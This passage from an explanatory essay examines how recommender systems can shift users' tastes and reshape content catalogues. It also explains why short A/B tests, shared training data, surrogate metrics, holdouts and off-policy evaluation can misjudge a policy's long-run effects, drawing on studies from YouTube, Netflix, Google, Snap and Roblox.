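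A direct test would compare the later preferences of people who used a long-horizon recommender with those of people who used a myopic one. YouTube compared both kinds in its three-week test of SlateQ, but the published results cover only engagement. Evidence from real users supports the claim that feeds can change opinions and lasting choices, at least sometimes, but the evidence that long-horizon training makes this worse still comes only from simulations.

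### Which shifts are bad?

People often acquire tastes they are glad to have. Someone who knows nothing about opera may come to love it after a few good recommendations. If opera is at 90 degrees to her initial taste, a penalty based on that taste gives the platform no credit for her enjoying opera. A recommender optimised only for her initial preferences would keep showing her what she liked on the day she joined. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want this, which is one reason they combine several measures.

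The random recommender isn't a neutral standard either. If 70% of the catalogue is football, a random feed is 70% football, and users' "natural" tastes will drift towards it. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by spreading the simulated content evenly around the circle. On a real platform, the recommender has already influenced which providers stayed and what they make, so even a random selection from the catalogue partly reflects that influence.

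Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a related problem with rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of what the user likes. If something at work gets her interested in politics, the platform will keep recommending items that match her old interests. To avoid that, the model would have to separate changes in her interests caused by the recommender from those that would have happened anyway.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a recommender's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. Without either incentive, a user can still change her mind because of a good argument in a video, but the recommender gains nothing by arranging it. A penalty for moving users away from their initial tastes rewards the recommender for preventing that change. Such a penalty is easier to write down, but it can penalise a good lecture as heavily as propaganda.

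Asking users whether they approve of how they have changed would catch some bad cases, such as people who regret how much time they spend on the app. It works less well when their standards for judging have changed too. Someone who has become angrier about politics may sincerely say she is better informed now. Krueger and colleagues note that the same problem affects any system trained on human feedback, since changing people's preferences is one way to get more favourable feedback from them.

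Users may also resist changes to their preferences on their own. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their underlying preferences from drifting too far. Under certain conditions, these users are better off on a platform that adapts its recommendations to limit the drift. They also consume less there, so a platform whose revenue depends on the time people spend on it would have a reason not to adapt.

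### From changed tastes to a changed catalogue

When users' tastes change, so does the demand that providers face. In the earlier example with two channels, suppose the recommender gradually turns ten of the 40 chess fans into cooking fans. The split between cooking and chess goes from 60/40 to 70/30, so both channels now make cooking videos. The remaining 30 chess fans have nothing to watch, although their tastes never changed.

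The process can then reinforce itself. If the catalogue has only cooking videos, even a random recommender can show chess fans nothing else. Some may develop a taste for cooking, and the rest may leave. Either way, the platform's data will show even less demand for chess, which gives new providers less reason to make chess videos.

The X experiment shows an early step of this process on a real platform. The accounts that people began to follow gained an audience that no longer depended on the algorithm. Chronological feeds contain only posts from followed accounts, and people who had switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't. Gauthier and colleagues didn't measure whether those accounts then posted more, or whether others changed what they posted to attract the same followers.

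## Why do short-run metrics mislead?

Platforms usually test a new recommender on some of their users before launching it to everyone. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, pooled the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They report that large platforms run at least 10,000 tests a year, and that a typical test lasts three days to three months. A test this short can favour a policy that does worse over time. It may miss harm to providers, end before users have adjusted, or count engagement that users don't value.

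### One catalogue for both groups

Suppose a provider gets 1,000 views a day and leaves if it gets fewer than 800. A new policy would cut its views by 40%. In a user-split test on 5% of users, who account for 50 of its daily views, the provider loses 20 views. Its total falls to 980 and it stays. At full launch, its total falls to 600 and it leaves.

A bigger test doesn't solve the problem. If half of all users are in the treated group, the provider still gets exactly 800 views, which is enough for it to stay. If more than half are, the provider leaves, but both groups lose it, so most of the harm cancels out when the platform compares the groups.

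Some made-up figures for the average user's daily minutes show how far the test can be from the truth.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Provider still there | 60 | 62 |
| Provider gone | 55 | 58 |

The test compares the two figures in the top row, so the new policy looks 2 minutes better, but launching it takes users from 60 minutes to 58. (The old policy would lose more from the provider's exit because it showed that provider more often.) The six-user example had the same pattern over time, with the myopic recommender ahead in the first period and behind afterwards.

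Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the effect that a platform should want to know as

$$\tau^{*} = \mathbb{E}_{D(\pi_1)}[Y(\pi_1)] - \mathbb{E}_{D(\pi_0)}[Y(\pi_0)]$$

Y is the outcome, such as daily minutes, and π₀ and π₁ are the old and new policies. D(π) is the mix of users, items and providers that results when policy π serves everyone. In the example, τ* is 58 − 60 = −2. A small test measures both policies in a mix very close to D(π₀), so it gives 62 − 60 = +2.

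Small tests can also understate how good a policy is. Zheng and Zhao, who work at Roblox, a platform for user-made games, expect this to happen more often with good policies than with bad ones. Providers have no reason to adapt to a policy that reaches 5% of users, so the test misses any changes they would make after a launch. When Roblox redesigned its thumbnail format, tests before launch showed no significant effect, but later analyses found an improvement, possibly because creators had by then made new thumbnails to suit the format. Changes to Roblox's ranking also did better after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao give no figures and don't explain how they ruled out the effects of other changes at the time, so this evidence is only suggestive.

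They recommend widening a test in stages, for example to half of all users, and checking whether the measured effect changes. That would help with thumbnails, but it would give no warning about the provider with 1,000 views, because the measured effect stays at +2 minutes until more than half of users have the new policy.

The co-diverted test that Su and colleagues used for exploration can detect this kind of exit. If the treated group has 5% of users and 5% of providers, each provider starts with roughly its usual 1,000 views, because the audience and the pool of providers shrink by the same proportion. If the new policy cuts this to 600 and the provider leaves as a result, only the treated users lose it.

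### Recommenders that learn from each other

In a user-split test, the effects of the treatment also leak between the groups through training data, because platforms usually train both recommenders on the pooled records of both groups. This is how the control group in the earlier exploration example came to see a video that the treated group had discovered. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

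This bias can make the worse recommender score higher. Suppose the best video a platform knows about pleases 50% of viewers, and one it hasn't discovered would please 60%. A recommender that never explores keeps showing the first video. Another uses a tenth of its showings to test new videos, which please 20% of viewers on average. At first it pleases only 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47% of viewers, but it soon finds the better video and then pleases 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56%.

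| Viewers pleased | Running alone | Sharing data in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Never explores | 50% | 60% |
| Explores a tenth of the time | 56% | 56% |

In the test, the recommender that never explores benefits from its rival's exploration and scores 4 points higher. If the platform launches it to everyone, that exploration stops, and it scores 6 points lower than its rival would have, had the rival been launched instead.

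Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove a general version of this result for bandits. They measure how far an algorithm falls short of always picking the best item. If an algorithm never explores, its expected shortfall grows in proportion to the number of recommendations when it runs alone, but stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with an algorithm that explores.

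By the same theory, a shared-data test can be trusted when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, since the extra exploration also lowers its results in the test. For example, a recommender that spent half its showings on untested videos would please 40% of viewers whether or not it shared data, and the test would correctly rank it last. Li and colleagues suggest gradually giving more traffic to the apparent winner. If overall performance gets worse as its share grows, the test has probably picked the wrong one.

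Brennan and colleagues looked for this leak in a large commercial recommender. The experiment boosted recently published content in a quarter of countries and left the rest as a control. Viewing of recent content also rose in control countries, and it rose more where users' past viewing had overlapped more with that of users in treated countries. In the treated countries, overlap in viewing with other treated countries made almost no difference. We would expect this pattern if the control recommender was learning from treated users. But the analysis compares countries before and after the change, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't rigorous proof of the cause.

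Data from one group can affect the other group's recommender even if neither recommender explores. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a platform that ranks videos by a weighted sum of the predicted chance that the user will finish the video and the predicted time she will spend watching it. If the treated group's formula gives more weight to watching time, that group sees more long videos. The pooled data then contain more long videos than the control recommender would have produced, which changes the predictions for both groups.

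### What it costs to keep the groups apart

The simplest remedy is a *data-diverted* test, in which each recommender trains only on its own group's records. Both recommenders then have less data, which may affect one more than the other. Si instead keeps all the records but weights them differently. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and long videos make up 70% of the treated group's records and 30% of the control group's. Half of the pooled records are then of long videos, and each of these has a 70% chance of coming from the treated group. To train the treated recommender, Si weights each record by its chance of coming from the treated group, divided by that group's share of users. Long videos get a weight of 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 and short ones 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Long videos then make up 70% of the weighted data, as they do in the treated group's own records. Si tested this method only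 in simulations.

In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tried a cruder version in live advertising auctions. Before training the new model, they discarded records from the old one if the two models disagreed too much about which ad to show or how much to bid. With suitable limits on disagreement, the new model's click rate and cost per click were closer to those of a model trained without interference than when the two models shared all their records or none. The best limits depended on the setting, so a platform would have to find its own.

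These methods stop the data leak, but both groups still share the same providers. Brennan and colleagues also simulated tests that separate more than the data, using 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst ordinary tests, the measured acceptance rate for recommendations was nearly ten times the true rate. Co-diverted tests reduced the error most at the setting they highlight. Assigning whole clusters of similar users to one recommender reduced the error least and gave less precise results, but didn't shrink either group's catalogue.

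A smaller catalogue is a disadvantage. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect at Snap by giving every group the same recommender and varying how much of the catalogue and the audience each group contained. The study covered new and little-tested content, which co-diverted tests mostly study. The first two groups in the table differ only in their share of creators, and the third also has fewer viewers.

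| Group | View time | Videos watched to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of viewers, 70% of creators | Baseline | Baseline |
| 10% of viewers, 10% of creators | −12.3% | −19.0% |
| 2% of viewers, 2% of creators | −29.8% | −41.8% |

No policy had changed, so these losses come from the test design. (The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, because users also watched established content, which the experiment didn't restrict.) Shen and colleagues explain the losses by the quality of the best match available. A recommender choosing from fewer videos is less likely to have an excellent one for a particular viewer. They model the loss as

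$$L(p) = 1 - p^{1/\alpha}$$

where p is the fraction of the catalogue that remains and α describes how quickly excellent matches become rare. For completed videos they estimate α at 9.2. Going from 70% of creators to 10% leaves a seventh of the catalogue, and the formula then returns the measured loss of 19%. The size of the platform doesn't appear in it, so a platform with ten times as many videos would lose just as much. Other formulas that fit the data about equally well do make the loss shrink as the catalogue grows, but so slowly that the practical advice hardly changes.

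If a platform accepts a loss of at most 5% in view time, each group needs 47% of all users and creators, so the platform can run only one such test at a time. If it accepts a loss of at most 5% in completed videos, it can't run a two-group test at all. Comparing two equally isolated groups cancels out much of the loss, but both groups still get a poorer service than the one the platform would launch.

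Isolation also affects the creators. Those in the 10% group received 32.1% less viewing of their new content than creators whom Snap showed to 70% of viewers, and they uploaded 2.4% less. In the 2% group, viewing was 46.3% lower and uploads were 3.6% lower. The test itself could therefore push a fragile provider below its viability threshold, under either recommender. Shen and colleagues suggest cluster tests when the catalogue divides into nearly separate parts. Another option is to alternate the whole platform between the two policies. That keeps the catalogue whole, but it works poorly for measuring provider exits, because a provider who quits under the new policy may not return when the old one does.

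### Users take months to adjust

Even if the catalogue never changed, a short test could end before users had fully adjusted their behaviour. Google studied this problem in its search advertising more than a decade ago. People who see poor ads learn to ignore ads, which Google's engineers called *ads blindness*, and people who see good ones become more willing to click. Suppose showing more ads raises revenue by 10% in a two-week test, but users become 15% less likely to click over the following months. Revenue is then 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 of its old level, a loss of 6.5%.

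In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain how Google separated what users had learned from the direct effect of the ads in front of them. After a test that usually lasted about three months, Google showed both groups of users identical ads for a *post-period*. Any difference in clicking during that time had to come from what the users had seen before.

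The post-period gives no results until the test is over, so Google added a second comparison. Each day it picked a new random set of users from a large pool that normally saw the old system, and showed them the new one for that day only. These users and the long-term treated group saw the same ads on the same day but had different histories, so comparing them daily let Google measure the learning as it happened. In ten experiments, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

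The main cause was the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on earlier. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measure quality by how relevant the ad was and how good the page it linked to was. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

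People react to ads differently in different settings. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension, and hiding 82% of the ads increased time on the site by only 6%. But replacing targeted ads with untargeted ones sharply reduced ad clicks and long-run engagement. This fits Google's finding that ad quality matters, but gives less support to the idea that showing fewer ads brings people back.

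Changes to recommendations can take months to show their full effect. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a ranking change on a social platform's daily users typically takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, about 15% of it is visible after a week and 28% after two weeks. In Kuaishou's test of its retention system, the gains kept growing for about 80 days before levelling off.

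Sometimes the effect even reverses over time. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality checks, such as those against clickbait. After a month the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years it was less active than other users. Sigerson and colleagues list both cases among the exceptions to a general rule that short-run and long-run effects have the same sign.

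### More engagement, but is it worth more to the user?

Even a test that runs for years measures only what people do. If a policy changes someone's tastes and she then watches for 45 minutes a day instead of 30, the extra 15 minutes show that the feed suits her present tastes, but not whether she is glad to have those tastes or would have chosen the change beforehand. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, which separated these questions, the recommender with the highest engagement scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial tastes.

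With real people, researchers can at least compare what users engage with and what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking showed people more posts that were emotionally charged and hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also didn't prefer the political posts the ranking selected.

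In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. These feeds had even less in common with the engagement-maximising order than random feeds did, partly because the engagement-maximising feed put less trustworthy material near the top. This suggests that, for news, a platform can't assume that a feed with more engagement is closer to what its users would choose on reflection, though it doesn't mean that people dislike whatever they click on.

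Asking people what they want has its own difficulties. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports an experiment that built feeds from interviews with users. Participants preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%, and otherwise had no preference. A more structured manual method did much worse, at 33% against 28% for the baseline, so the result depends heavily on how researchers ask. People may also ask for things that aren't good for them or for others. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced angry and partisan posts but might show people more of what they already agreed with. In the news study, by contrast, people's own feeds contained about as much from the other political side as the engagement-maximising feed did.

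These studies all measure the gap at one point in time. None follows users while a long-horizon recommender changes their tastes, which is when engagement would be most misleading. People's standards can change along with their tastes, so a platform would learn more by surveying the same people before and after a test than by surveying them only at the end.

### How well do proxies predict?

Platforms can't wait years for every decision, so they use a *proxy metric*, which they can measure quickly, in place of a slow outcome such as retention. A *surrogate index* combines one or more proxies into a prediction of the long-run outcome. The platform calculates the index for each user in a short test and compares the two groups' averages.

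For this to give the right answer, the proxies must carry the whole effect of the new policy. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, Z] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]$$

where Y is the long-run outcome, S is the set of proxies and Z is the policy the user got. Once the platform knows S, knowing Z should tell it nothing more about Y. Suppose one policy raises first-week watch time by 5% with good lectures, and another raises it by 5% with clickbait that people tire of after a month. An index based only on watch time gives both the same forecast, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. The link between S and Y must also be causal and must still hold in the new test.

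Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked how well such an index works at Netflix, using 200 tests of personalisation algorithms with 1,098 variants in all. Their simple index used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. The statistical conclusion after 14 days agreed with the one after 63 days about 95% of the time.

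That figure overstates how well the index predicts, because most variants had no statistically significant effect at either point, and an index that always predicted "no effect" would also have agreed most of the time. The first 14 days also make up more than a fifth of the 63-day average that the index was predicting. The results for successful variants are more informative. Of the variants that the index would have launched, 79% were also significantly positive after 63 days, and the index identified 65% of all the variants that were significantly positive after 63 days. None of the variants it would have launched turned out to be significantly harmful.

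This trade-off is probably worthwhile for Netflix. It would need about 1 / 0.65 = 1.54 times as many tests to find as many improvements as before, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that shortening tests from two months to two weeks would let it run up to four times as many.

The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted broadly agree that proxies often rank policies correctly. They considered sign reversals rare, and thought the published literature exaggerates how common they are because reversals make interesting papers. Microsoft engineers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts also said elaborate indices often do no better than the short-run value of the metric the platform cares about.

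This is a serious defence of short tests, since a platform choosing between two policies mainly needs to know which is better. But the same experts say that systematic evidence is scarce. Platforms stop tests that look obviously bad and reserve long tests for their most important changes, so the long tests aren't a fair sample. The experts also say that reversals are more common in some areas, including content quality, and choosing between better and worse content is a large part of a recommender's job.

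Proxies are less reliable when a platform learns them from ordinary user records. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that Pinterest users whose sessions lasted longer than five minutes typically returned about 2.2 hours sooner than those with shorter sessions, but notes that this is only a correlation. People with more free time might both have longer sessions and return sooner, in which case making sessions longer wouldn't bring anyone back sooner. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment on advertising at the radio service Pandora, in which several methods based on such records sometimes got even the direction of the long-run effect wrong.

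A proxy can also stop working because a platform starts optimising for it. One expert gave the example of a platform that knows users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If it sends everyone a notification every seventh day, more users will be active on day 7, but that is little evidence that more will be active on day 60. A recommender trained to maximise a proxy does this kind of optimisation constantly.

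### What the remedies miss when the catalogue moves

The Netflix study shows that two weeks of a user-split test predict its result at two months. Both measurements come from groups that share a catalogue, and Zhang and colleagues note that their 63-day benchmark is accurate only if the groups don't affect each other. In the earlier example, the provider with 980 views is still there on day 14 and day 63, so an index would correctly predict the test's 2-minute gain but not the 2-minute loss after launch. Netflix may also be an easy case, because it licenses or commissions its titles and doesn't depend on uploaders who might quit after a bad month.

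A *long-run holdout* keeps some users on the old system after a launch. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how Facebook withholds all of its tested changes from a group of users to measure the changes' combined effect over time. Such groups are good for detecting slow changes in users, but they can't show the effect of losing a provider. Once the new policy has driven the provider away, holdout users spend 55 minutes a day under the old policy with the new catalogue, while everyone else spends 58. The comparison therefore shows a gain of 3 minutes, when the launch actually reduced daily use by 2. Running the holdout for longer doesn't correct this, because the provider is still missing for both groups. Google's post-periods have the same limitation, and Hohnhold and colleagues warn that experiments on users can't capture how advertisers and publishers respond.

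Another option is to skip the live test and estimate the new policy's results from old records. *Off-policy evaluation* does this with the same weights that YouTube used in training, the new policy's probability of making a recommendation divided by the old policy's. For a one-step reward, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\beta(a_i|s_i)}\, r_i$$

where n is the number of records. As in training, the weights can't help with recommendations that the old policy never made. As Oh and colleagues mention in their review of the field, one proposed remedy is to consider only new policies that stay within what the log covers. That excludes many of the policies a platform might want to try in order to widen its catalogue.

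Even a log that covers everything comes from the old catalogue. If the new policy shows a provider's videos 40% less often, each logged view of them gets a weight of 0.6, so a day's 1,000 views count as 600. The estimate still includes the enjoyment from those 600 views, although the provider would have left and nobody would have seen the videos. A long horizon makes this worse, because the estimate then also depends on what the platform could have shown after providers had left, joined or changed what they make.

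Of these tools, only simulators can let the catalogue change before a launch. A simulated provider can quit at 800 views, and the platform can run the old and new policies on two complete copies of the same world. But someone has to write the simulator's rules, and the results can depend on them. In EcoAgent's simulator, replacing a curved relation between attention and satisfaction with a straight one removed most of the benefit for providers. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested remedies for feedback loops over several rounds of simulation or in live tests. They also found a shortage of simulators shared between research groups, which makes it hard to tell whether two studies' results differ because of the recommenders or only because of the simulators' rules.

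Live measurements of providers could make these rules less arbitrary. For example, Shen and colleagues' results imply that creators upload roughly 0.75% less for every 10% of viewing they lose on new content. A simulator could use that figure directly for uploads, but it would still need a separate estimate of how many creators eventually quit, which a two-month experiment may be too short to provide.
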